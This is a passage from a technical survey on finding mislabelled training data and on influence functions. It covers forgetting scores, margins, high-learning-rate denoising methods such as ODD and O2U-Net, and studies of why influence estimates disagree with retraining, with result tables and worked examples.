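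Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in both halves. They measured how well each score found the changed labels by its AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the table, learning time is the epoch in the first stage from which the network classifies an example correctly until the stage ends. Accuracy and confidence are cumulative over that stage, and the combined score uses both learning and forgetting.

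| Dataset | Forgetting events | Learning time | Accuracy | Confidence | Second-split forgetting time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| EMNIST | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

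Counting forgetting events did worst on all five datasets, and on three of them it was worse than guessing. Maini and colleagues suspect that the network often learns wrong labels so late that it has little time left to forget them. An example with the results 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 has no forgetting events, even though the network's prediction matched its label only at the last check. Toneva and colleagues got better results with wrong labels, but they trained for 200 epochs, whereas Maini and colleagues stopped after 100, or earlier if the network had fitted everything. The length of training may explain part of the difference.

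In Maini and colleagues' results, second-split forgetting time used alone beats the other scores only on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, although they state that it does so on every dataset. Average accuracy during ordinary training does better on CIFAR-100, and average confidence does better on CIFAR-10. The combined score is the best or joint best on every dataset.

Second-split forgetting time depends little on how rare an example is, and this is the stronger argument for using it. Maini and colleagues built a 20-class dataset from CIFAR-100 in which each class had five subgroups, of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 pictures. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, while second-split forgetting time hardly did. When they retrained on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, removing the pictures the network had forgotten earliest improved test accuracy. Removing the pictures it had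 learned last did little better than removing pictures at random.

Still, a network can quickly forget a correctly labelled picture. When Maini and colleagues trained one to tell horses from aeroplanes, the pictures it forgot earliest included horses against blue skies and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. The network had apparently been relying on the background. Quickly forgotten pictures can help diagnose such problems, but someone cleaning the dataset would have to look at each picture before deleting it.

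The method also depends on the learning rate in the second stage. If that rate is very low, a large network can fit the new half without forgetting the old one, and if it is very high, the network may forget everything. Other researchers have used high learning rates to expose wrong labels. Each run scores only the first half of the data, so scoring the rest requires repeating the procedure with the halves swapped.

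### Margins and confidence

A forgetting count records only whether an answer is right or wrong. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, also measure by how much. They use the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities:

margin = logit of the recorded label − largest other logit

area under the margin = average margin over the epochs of training

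If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog" and the network gives "dog" a logit of 1 and "bird" a logit of 4, the margin is 1 − 4 = −3. Training on this picture pushes the network towards "dog", but training on similar birds that are labelled correctly pushes it back towards "bird". A mislabelled example should therefore have a low average margin, even if the network never learns its label and so never forgets it.

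It is hard to know how low an average margin must be to suggest a wrong label. With 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures also had a negative average margin. Pleiss and colleagues set a threshold by adding an invented class. In a dataset with ten real classes, they move a random eleventh of the examples into an eleventh class, so the labels of those examples are all wrong. They train the network until the learning rate first drops, roughly halfway through normal training, and find the average margin that 99% of the moved examples fall below. They count any other example at or below this threshold as mislabelled. They then repeat the process with different examples in the invented class, to check the ones moved in the first run.

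When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, a network trained on all the examples misclassified 43.3% of the test pictures. After Pleiss and colleagues removed the examples below the threshold, the error fell to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained only on correctly labelled pictures. Removing 13% of the original CIFAR-100 reduced the error by 1.2 percentage points. Some of the removed pictures may only have been ambiguous, so this doesn't show that 13% of the labels were wrong. The method, like its competitors, was least accurate on datasets with many classes and few wrong labels, which are common in practice.

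For text classifiers, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, plot every example on a map with two coordinates:

confidence = mean probability of the recorded label over the epochs

variability = standard deviation of that probability

Probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 over four epochs give a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.30, so the example is ambiguous for the model. An example whose probability stays at 0.1 has low confidence and no variability, which marks it as hard to learn. A forgetting count of zero could mean that the model learned the example at once or that it never did, but the map places these two cases far apart.

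Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that test common sense. They flipped the labels of 1% of the examples, choosing only easy ones, and trained a simple detector that used only confidence. It separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly in a balanced test. When they applied it to the original data and checked samples by hand, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the rest. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. The hand checks are more informative than the perfect score, because a flipped label on an easy question is about the easiest kind of error to detect.

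The same study tried using forgetting events to choose training data for a language task. RoBERTa-large reached 75.5% accuracy when trained on the most forgotten third of WinoGrande, compared with 73.3% for a random third. But on a separately collected set of similar questions, the random third did slightly better, at 85.6% against 84.8%. The third with the highest variability did better than either on both tests, at 78.7% and 87.6%. When trained on only the most variable 17% of the data, the model performed at chance level until the researchers replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

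### Scores from the first few epochs

Paul and colleagues wanted to rank examples without waiting for a full training run. They defined two scores, which they average over several runs with different starting weights:

GraNd = average length of the example's gradient

EL2N = average length of (predicted probabilities − recorded label)

For EL2N, the label is a list with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. If the network predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes and the recorded class is the first, the prediction minus the label is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which has a length of about 0.37. If the recorded class is the second, the length is about 1.07.

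GraNd comes from considering a single training step. Removing an example from the step changes the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. An example with a short gradient therefore has little immediate effect, though one with a long gradient may also have little effect, since gradients can cancel out. EL2N approximates GraNd when the gradients of the different logits are about equally long and at right angles to one another.

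Paul and colleagues used EL2N scores from epoch 20 to remove the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, and about a quarter of CIFAR-100, without losing accuracy. Scores averaged over ten networks worked better than scores from a single network. Ten runs of 20 epochs add up to 200 epochs, the length of a full training run, so the early scores save computation only if researchers reuse them.

High EL2N scores have the same ambiguity as high forgetting counts. When Paul and colleagues trained on only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and it left out more after they randomised 10% of the labels. They recommend choosing the range of scores with a validation set, which requires holding back some reliable data.

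The original version of the paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, confirmed the results for EL2N at epoch 20 but not this one. Removing examples by their GraNd scores from untrained networks worked no better than removing them at random, and the scores closely followed the length of the input vector, which for a picture is the overall size of its pixel values. This is easiest to understand in a linear classifier, where the length of the gradient is the length of the prediction error multiplied by the length of the input. Before training, the error is about the same for every example, so the scores vary mainly with the length of the input.

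Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in Flax, the library that Paul and colleagues had used. A request for the checkpoint at step 0 loaded the latest checkpoint instead, because the code treated 0 as if no step had been given. The scores attributed to untrained networks therefore came from trained ones. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper. In Kirsch's tests, GraNd scores from later epochs did work, and they correlated strongly with EL2N and forgetting counts.

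### Forgetting without class labels

Pretraining text has no class labels for a language model to get right and then wrong, so researchers have defined forgetting in other ways. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) treats it as drift on the pretraining data while a model learns a new task. The drift shrinks considerably if training also includes pretraining text, even text the model generates itself. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights. Drift on a whole body of text gives no score for a single document, so it can't show which documents the model has forgotten.

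*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) measures something closer to a forgetting event. It records whether researchers can extract training-set email addresses from the model at successive checkpoints. An address counts as forgotten if they could extract it earlier but no longer can. Models repeatedly memorised and forgot addresses throughout training, and some forgotten addresses became extractable again when later training text overlapped with them. Like the minibatch shortcut, this method misses any change that reverses between two checks.

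Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, use the loss on a memorised sequence instead of a yes-or-no test. They broke down changes in this loss over training and over the weights of the Pythia language models. For sequences that occur many times in the training data, other training text often worked against memorisation and caused forgetting. Eichin and colleagues take this to be why such sequences need so many repetitions. Maini and colleagues describe a similar mechanism for wrong labels, but here the forgotten text may be correct, so forgetting alone is not evidence of an error.

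## Using SGD noise to expose wrong labels, from 2019

A forgetting count can only reveal a wrong label that the network has learned and then forgotten. Another approach is to try to keep the network from learning wrong labels, at least for a while, so that mislabelled examples stand out by their high loss. The usual way is to train with a high learning rate, which makes SGD noisier.

### What sets the size of the noise

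A minibatch gradient is the full gradient plus SGD noise, so each training step amounts to:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (full gradient + noise)

The noise averages to zero over all possible minibatches, and its variance shrinks as the minibatch grows. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (2020) found that doubling the batch size halved the variance, as expected for an average.

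For the same progress, a higher learning rate adds more noise, even though it multiplies both the noise and the full gradient. If the full gradient hardly changes along the way, it moves the weights as far in one step at a learning rate of 0.1 as in ten steps at 0.01. But the ten small steps have independent noise terms, which partly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of √10 × 0.01, or about 0.03, times that of a single noise term, compared with 0.1 times for the large step. The variance for the same progress is therefore proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so raising the learning rate tenfold adds as much noise as cutting the batch size to a tenth.

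### Why wrong labels may stay unfitted

With minibatches of 128 pictures, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps. The average minibatch contains about 13 frogs, and nearly all push the network towards the same answer, so it learns what frogs look like despite the noise. The frog labelled "truck" appears in only one of the 391 minibatches, and the other steps may undo its effect before it appears again. Once the learning rate falls, the noise shrinks and the network can retain what it learns from a single picture.

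Experiments support some of this. In *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020), Song, Hu and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet after replacing 20% or 40% of the labels with uniformly random ones. At learning rates near 0.1, losses fell on correctly labelled examples but stayed high on randomly labelled ones, where their distribution was much the same whatever share of the data had random labels. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) reports that the test accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels started to fall around epoch 40, when the learning rate was divided by ten, and concludes that a lower rate helps the network fit wrong labels.

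It is still a conjecture that the noise causes this. Song and colleagues call the way SGD regularises a network "by and large an open question". A high learning rate also lengthens the step along the full gradient, which could by itself keep the network out of the narrow minimum it needs to fit one odd example. Separating the two explanations would require varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate, but Song and colleagues used minibatches of 128 in their CIFAR experiments.

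Large batches might even reduce the effect of wrong labels. *O2U-Net* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2019) begins training with a large batch for this purpose. Random errors in a large batch push in different directions and tend to cancel. If SGD noise were the only protection, a large batch should make the effect of wrong labels worse.

In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) added randomly labelled pictures that belonged to none of the CIFAR-10 classes to every training step. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, adding enough of these pictures slowed the fitting of the wrong labels and raised test accuracy. Adding randomly labelled pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes lowered test accuracy. Wei and colleagues analyse the extra gradients as SGD noise, but they also suggest that the extra pictures use up the network's capacity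 to memorise, so the experiment doesn't settle the cause. Their method also doesn't score individual examples.

### On-the-fly Data Denoising

Song and colleagues used the gap in losses to develop On-the-fly Data Denoising (ODD), a method for removing wrong labels during training. A loss threshold is hard to choose without knowing how many labels are wrong. To set it, ODD estimates the losses that uniformly random labels would have, using only the last layer of the network.

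1. Train on all the examples for E epochs at a high learning rate.
2. Draw a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and set the negative ones to zero. The list stands in for the features that the earlier layers would compute from a picture.
3. Pass the list through the last layer to get logits, pick a class at random and compute the loss for that class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and set the threshold at the p-th percentile of the simulated losses.
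5. Drop every training example whose loss reaches the threshold, and continue training on the rest.

For example, logits of 2, 0.5 and −1 give losses of 0.24, 1.74 and 3.24 for the three classes, and a random label is equally likely to produce each loss. The simulation needs no images and takes almost no time. With p = 10, ODD should remove about 90% of examples with uniformly random labels.

The simulated losses don't exactly match the real ones. On ImageNet with 40% random labels, a threshold at the 80th percentile should have removed a fifth of those labels, or 8% of the dataset, but it removed 0.6%. At the 50th percentile, ODD removed 27.6% of the dataset instead of about 20%. The real losses are evidently less spread out than the simulated ones. A low percentile still works because most correctly labelled examples have much lower losses. At the 10th percentile, ODD removed 40.2% of the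 dataset.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 1% to 40% random labels, ODD found 84–88% of the wrong labels, and 88–92% of the examples it removed were mislabelled. To measure how much the removal helped, Song and colleagues trained WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, for 200 epochs and applied the threshold after epoch 75 with p = 10. The table shows accuracy in per cent on correctly labelled validation pictures.

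| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 20% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.5 | 84.4 | 69.6 | 55.7 |
| ODD | 94.7 | 92.8 | 77.2 | 72.4 |
| Luo, Zhu and Pfister | 96.2 | 94.9 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| ODD with mixup | 95.6 | 95.5 | 79.1 | 76.5 |

ODD improves greatly on standard training, but a method by Luo, Zhu and Pfister does better in all four comparisons without removing any training examples. It limits how sharply the network's outputs can change. With 40% wrong labels, ODD overtakes it only when combined with mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. With 20%, the combination stays behind on both datasets, although Song and colleagues mention only CIFAR-10 as an exception. On ImageNet, ODD alone came out ahead, at 77.5% against 75.2% with 20% wrong labels and 74.8% against 73.2% with 40%.

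WebVision is a more relevant test because its labelling errors are real. It contains 2.4 million pictures found by searching Google and Flickr for the ImageNet classes. ODD removed 9.3% of the examples and raised accuracy on WebVision from 69.7% to 74.6%, compared with 73.4% for Luo's method. The choice of percentile hardly mattered, since every value from 1 to 80 gave at least 74.0% accuracy.

On Clothing1M, a million web pictures of clothes in 14 classes, ODD reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for standard training and 72.5% for the best of the other methods. This result is weak evidence about high learning rates, because Song and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, used an initial rate of only 0.001 and applied the threshold after one epoch. The wrong labels probably had high losses because the network hadn't had time to learn them.

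### Cycling the learning rate

O2U-Net (Huang et al., 2019) repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. Smith (2015) introduced such cycles in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks* to make training faster and more accurate. Huang and colleagues use them to make the network forget memorised labels and relearn them, so that they can measure each example's loss many times.

Huang and colleagues first train at a constant learning rate until validation accuracy levels off. They then switch to a smaller batch and repeatedly lower the learning rate linearly over several epochs before jumping back to the higher rate. After each epoch, they subtract the average loss over all examples from each example's loss. The examples for which this difference has the highest average over all the cycles are suspected of having wrong labels. They remove a fixed share of them and retrain from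 scratch.

When 10% of the labels in CIFAR-100 were randomly wrong, 90.8% of the examples that O2U-Net flagged with a ResNet-101 network were mislabelled. In the same comparison, ranking examples by their loss at a constant learning rate did no better than chance. This is surprisingly poor, since Huang and colleagues' plots show that a constant rate can separate the most obvious errors.

O2U-Net's cycles may matter less than its averaging. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) averaged each example's loss over an ordinary training run, without cycles, and flagged as many examples as there were errors. On CIFAR-100 with 20% random errors, this method missed 9.8% of the errors using a nine-layer network. In Huang and colleagues' tests, O2U-Net missed about 16% with the same share of errors and a nine-layer network. The comparison is rough because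 the two studies trained their networks differently, but it gives no reason to think that cycles are necessary.

Unlike ODD, O2U-Net also requires the user to specify what share of the labels is wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest estimating it by checking a small random sample by hand. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the user removes 10% of the examples, at least half of those removed will be correctly labelled. *CEC* (2024) compared O2U-Net with a newer method for speaker recognition. Given the correct share, O2U-Net did better at low label error rates because it wrongly flagged fewer difficult recordings as mislabelled.

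### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, also measure fluctuation during training, but in how strongly each pixel affects the logit of a picture's class rather than in the weight updates. They compute this effect at several checkpoints and measure how much it varies. A picture's score is the average variation over all its pixels, adjusted for the typical score in its class. The score doesn't separate variation caused by SGD noise from variation caused by the network still learning.

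Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained until the network fitted all of them. The pictures with shuffled labels had an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant, but with 50,000 pictures even a small one would be. The score is weak evidence about any one picture because the two groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 0.54. If both had normal distributions, a random picture with a shuffled label would outscore a random one from the rest only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

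Correctly labelled pictures with cluttered backgrounds or unusual viewpoints also get high scores. The meaning of a high score reverses during training. Over the first three epochs, the network was most accurate on the test pictures with high scores, but over the last three it was least accurate on them.

### When to apply the threshold

ODD depends on timing too. If the threshold is applied too early, many correctly labelled examples still have high losses, and if it is applied too late, the network has already fitted the wrong labels. Song and colleagues tried applying it after 25 to 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and found that ODD worked while the learning rate was high but did poorly once the rate had fallen. They illustrate the choice with a 200-epoch cosine schedule, where the learning rate is still 69% of its initial value after 75 epochs but only 15% after 150. The window is fairly wide,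 but someone with a new dataset has to find it without knowing which labels are wrong.

### Consistent mistakes

ODD assumes that wrong labels are less predictable than correct ones. This assumption fails when annotators always make the same mistake, because the network can learn the mistake as a pattern.

Suppose 20% of the leopards in a 100-class dataset are labelled "tiger". A network that has learned these proportions, but not the individual labels, gives a leopard a probability of 0.8 for "leopard" and 0.2 for "tiger", so the wrong label has a loss of 1.6. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over the 99 other classes, each class would get a probability of 0.002 and a loss of 6.2. ODD would remove these scattered errors but keep the "tiger" labels. At most four classes can have a probability above 0.2, so at most 4% of uniformly random labels can have a loss below 1.6, and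 a threshold at the 10th percentile of random-label losses must be above 1.6. Song and colleagues' experiments with artificial noise used only uniformly random errors, so they couldn't reveal this weakness.

Other loss-based methods have the same problem. When Huang and colleagues confined the errors in each CIFAR-100 class to one other class, the share of examples flagged by O2U-Net that were mislabelled dropped from 90.8% to 64.7%. In Pickler and colleagues' tests with 20% wrong labels, average loss missed 47% of such errors but only 9.8% of random ones. Average margin, the score proposed by Pleiss and colleagues, missed 22% of the class-to-class errors. Real errors seem to be harder to find than random ones but easier than class-to-class ones. Average loss missed 32% of them on Clothing1M and 36% on Food-101N, a collection of food photographs from the web.

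### Atypical examples

The other examples in a minibatch do little to help the network fit atypical examples, so a high learning rate can leave these unfitted too. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) note in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that the data alone may not be enough to tell atypical examples from mislabeled ones, and more SGD noise doesn't supply the missing information.

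"Leopard" was one of the most common labels among the examples that ODD flagged in the original CIFAR-100. Many of these pictures show tigers, so their labels are clearly wrong. Others show black panthers, which are leopards or jaguars with dark coats, so some of those labels may be correct. The remaining flagged pictures contain several objects or are ambiguous.

Song and colleagues tested ODD on groups of unequal size by merging CIFAR-100 classes and removing 30%, 50% or 70% of the pictures from some of the original classes. They report that ODD still did better than standard training. But even the smallest groups kept 150 training pictures each, so they were far from rare. Song and colleagues also shrank the same groups in the validation set, so poor results on them would have had less effect on average accuracy.

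### Beyond image classifiers

Song and colleagues tested ODD only on images. Later papers have reused O2U-Net's cycles, including on text. *Delving into Sample Loss Curve to Embrace Noisy and Imbalanced Data* (2022) uses a cyclical learning rate to produce loss curves for a second network, and *Learning with Silver Standard Data for Zero-shot Relation Extraction* (2022) uses cycles to select cleaner training data for identifying relations between things named in a text. Selecting text this way doesn't measure how many errors the method finds, though, and Pickler and colleagues leave both text and transformers, the networks behind today's language models, to future work.

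The results for image classifiers may not carry over to pretraining language models. An image classifier is typically trained on each picture dozens of times, so it can memorise wrong labels, though a high learning rate might prevent this. A language model that is trained on most of its text only once has much less opportunity to memorise errors. Its loss can also be high on good text, such as an unfamiliar name or a telephone number, because the text before it doesn't make it predictable.

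## Why influence functions disagreed with retraining, 2019–2023

Researchers still needed something like an influence function to find the examples behind a particular output. Koh and Liang had compared theirs with retraining, but only for linear models and one very small network. From 2019, researchers repeated the comparison with larger networks and with more data removed at once.

### Removing groups of examples

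An influence function extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight, so it should do badly at predicting the effect of removing a quarter of the training set. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using regularised logistic regression on five datasets, including MNIST and the Enron emails. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They chose the examples in many groups to be alike in some way, for example in having similar features or a large influence on the same query, because removing such groups should change the model most. They then retrained without each group and compared the actual change with the predicted one. For a query's loss, the predicted change is the sum of the influences of the group's members.

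The two rankings agreed closely, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But the predicted changes were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a query.

The underestimate has the same cause as in the regression with three points: removing examples also removes curvature, which the influence function ignores. The arithmetic is simplest for k identical copies of one example:

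change in a query's output when all k copies are removed ≈ k × influence of one copy / (1 − k × h)

Here h is the leverage of one copy, adapted to logistic regression. If h is 0.01, the influence function captures 99% of the effect of removing one copy, 50% of the effect of removing 50 copies, and 10% of the effect of removing 90. For groups in general, the correction is a Newton step that uses the curvature of the remaining examples. Its estimates were very close to the actual effects on most of the datasets.

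Underestimation barely affects the ranking of groups if they all need a similar correction. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the corrections differed so much that the predicted effects no longer correlated with the Newton estimates, and other data in which some predictions had the wrong sign. They couldn't explain why the predictions tracked the Newton estimates so much better on real datasets.

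Koh and colleagues also tested naturally occurring groups, such as the examples each crowdworker wrote for MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The groups' predicted and actual effects on test loss had correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. The number of examples a crowdworker had written didn't predict their effect on the model, so collecting more examples from the most productive people might not help. All of this was for logistic regression, and Koh and colleagues left open whether it holds for neural networks.

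### Depth, width, weight decay and the choice of query

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found much poorer agreement in neural networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because they could use a network small enough that they could compute its exact Hessian. They trained each network, removed one training example at a time, continued training from the existing weights and measured the change in loss on the test flower with the highest loss.

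Removing weight decay (L2 regularisation) from a network with one hidden layer of five units lowered the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects from 0.97 to 0.51. It also left the Hessian without an inverse until Basu and colleagues added damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also had lower correlations, especially beyond five layers, and the largest curvature of the loss rose with depth. For one deeper network, increasing the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Approximating the inverse Hessian instead of computing it exactly made little difference, so the solver wasn't the main problem.

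Basu and colleagues then moved to MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they took the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on a query image and compared the estimated effects with the measured ones. The table gives Spearman correlations for two queries: the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
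|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Each correlation comes from one query and 40 training images. With so few images, two unrelated rankings can easily reach a correlation of 0.3 by chance, so small differences in the table mean little. The decline from the small network to ResNet50 is too large to dismiss as chance. The benefit of weight decay is less consistent. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without it, ResNet18 by a wide margin.

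Agreement with retraining also depended on the query and the training examples chosen. With the small convolutional network and weight decay, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across MNIST queries for the 100 training images with the highest estimated influence. Agreement was much worse for images at the 30th percentile. Koh and Liang had tested their network only on the easier case, the images with the highest estimated influence.

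Removing groups of training examples gave no better results. For ResNet18, the correlations across various group sizes were between 0.01 and 0.21 on MNIST and between 0.01 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training pictures and a ResNet50 of 25.5 million weights, the correlations between estimated and measured effects were below 0.15 for two test pictures. But the measured effects were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss fell by 0.68 on one test picture and rose by 0.07 on the other. Removing one picture in 1.2 million would have a tiny effect by comparison, so nobody can tell from these correlations how good the estimates are. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of pictures to get a measurable effect.

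### Objections to the evaluation

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times per network and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attributed the difference from Basu and colleagues' results to the lack of statistical tests in that earlier study. Their test of depth may have been weak, since they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its weights.

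One of their two further objections was to Spearman's correlation, which ignores the size of the effects. They showed two networks with correlations of about 0.85, but the estimates matched the measured effects, apart from their scale, in one network and clearly didn't in the other. This is a good reason to distrust a high correlation, but it doesn't explain why the correlations for large networks are low.

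They also objected to retraining from the trained weights. On Iris, the loss on the query settled smoothly after an example was removed. On MNIST it fluctuated, which suggests the network had left the minimum where the estimates applied. Basu and colleagues had checked this shortcut against retraining from scratch and found similar correlations, but they hadn't shown it works for every network and dataset in their study.

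On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues also found that agreement with retraining fell sharply as networks grew, and was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. They conclude that there is no evidence that influence functions' explanations are inaccurate, because the validation is flawed. By the same reasoning, there would be no evidence that they are accurate either. Their results cast doubt on the effect of width and depth in tiny networks but do not explain the failure on larger ones.

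### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into parts. They compared the two through a chain of intermediate procedures, each making one more of the influence function's simplifications. The difference between neighbouring procedures measures how much the added simplification contributes to the disagreement.

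The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original random weights and retraining from the trained ones. If the loss is bowl-shaped, both lead to the same minimum. A network with more weights than examples has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. An influence function uses only the gradients and curvature at the trained weights, so it can't predict a move to a distant minimum. Bae and colleagues retrained from the same starting weights, with the same minibatch order, for as long as the original run. A different seed would add further variation.

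Damping causes the proximity gap. It acts like a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained weights. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty, so it can move the weights further.

The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Suppose training on the three points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) stopped at a slope of 1.5, short of the best slope of 1.643. Retraining without (1, 1) until it converges gives 1.692, an increase of 0.192. But continuing to train on all three points would have produced 0.143 of that increase. Only the other 0.049 is due to the missing point, so retraining overstates the point's effect here.

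Linearisation error comes from treating the network's outputs as linear in the weights and the loss as quadratic. The error grows sharply as more data is removed at once.

The remaining discrepancy is solver error, which arises because algorithms such as LiSSA only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian. Stopping LiSSA early also works like extra damping.

Bae and colleagues measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training set. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and approximated the curvature with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses. In the table, an MLP is a network of fully connected layers, an autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, and the transformer is a two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text.

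| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
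| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Distances in different rows aren't comparable, because the models' outputs differ in scale and number. Within each row, the largest part of the discrepancy comes from either the warm start or non-convergence. For AlexNet, almost all of it comes from the warm start, while for the transformer and VGG13, non-convergence contributes slightly more than the warm start. On CIFAR-10, the proximity and non-convergence gaps of the same four convolutional networks were between 2.9 and 6.5, and no linearisation or solver error exceeded 0.08. Linearisation and solver error are more than trivial only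 for the transformer, which is also the closest to the models that people now want to explain.

The near-zero linearisation errors are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. When a network's weights and predictions have to stay nearly the same, removing one random example from thousands hardly changes it, so even a poor estimate of that change would have a small error. The correlations between estimated and measured effects are a better test.

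In further experiments with MLPs on MNIST, stronger weight decay reduced all five parts, which fits most of what Basu and colleagues found. More damping reduced linearisation and solver error but widened the proximity gap. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and depth had no strong effect on any of the parts. So the depth effect in Basu and colleagues' Iris networks did not appear in two other studies of small networks, though agreement with retraining is worse in large convolutional networks than in small ones.

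### The proximal Bregman response function

Since linearisation and solver error are small, the influence function must be close to the procedure that comes just before them in the chain. Bae and colleagues call its result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the trained weights and z for the removed example, the PBRF is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

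The sum runs over all n training examples. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the network's output on example i has moved from what it was. If y is the output at θ, yˢ is the output at θˢ and Lᵢ is the loss as a function of the output, then

Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

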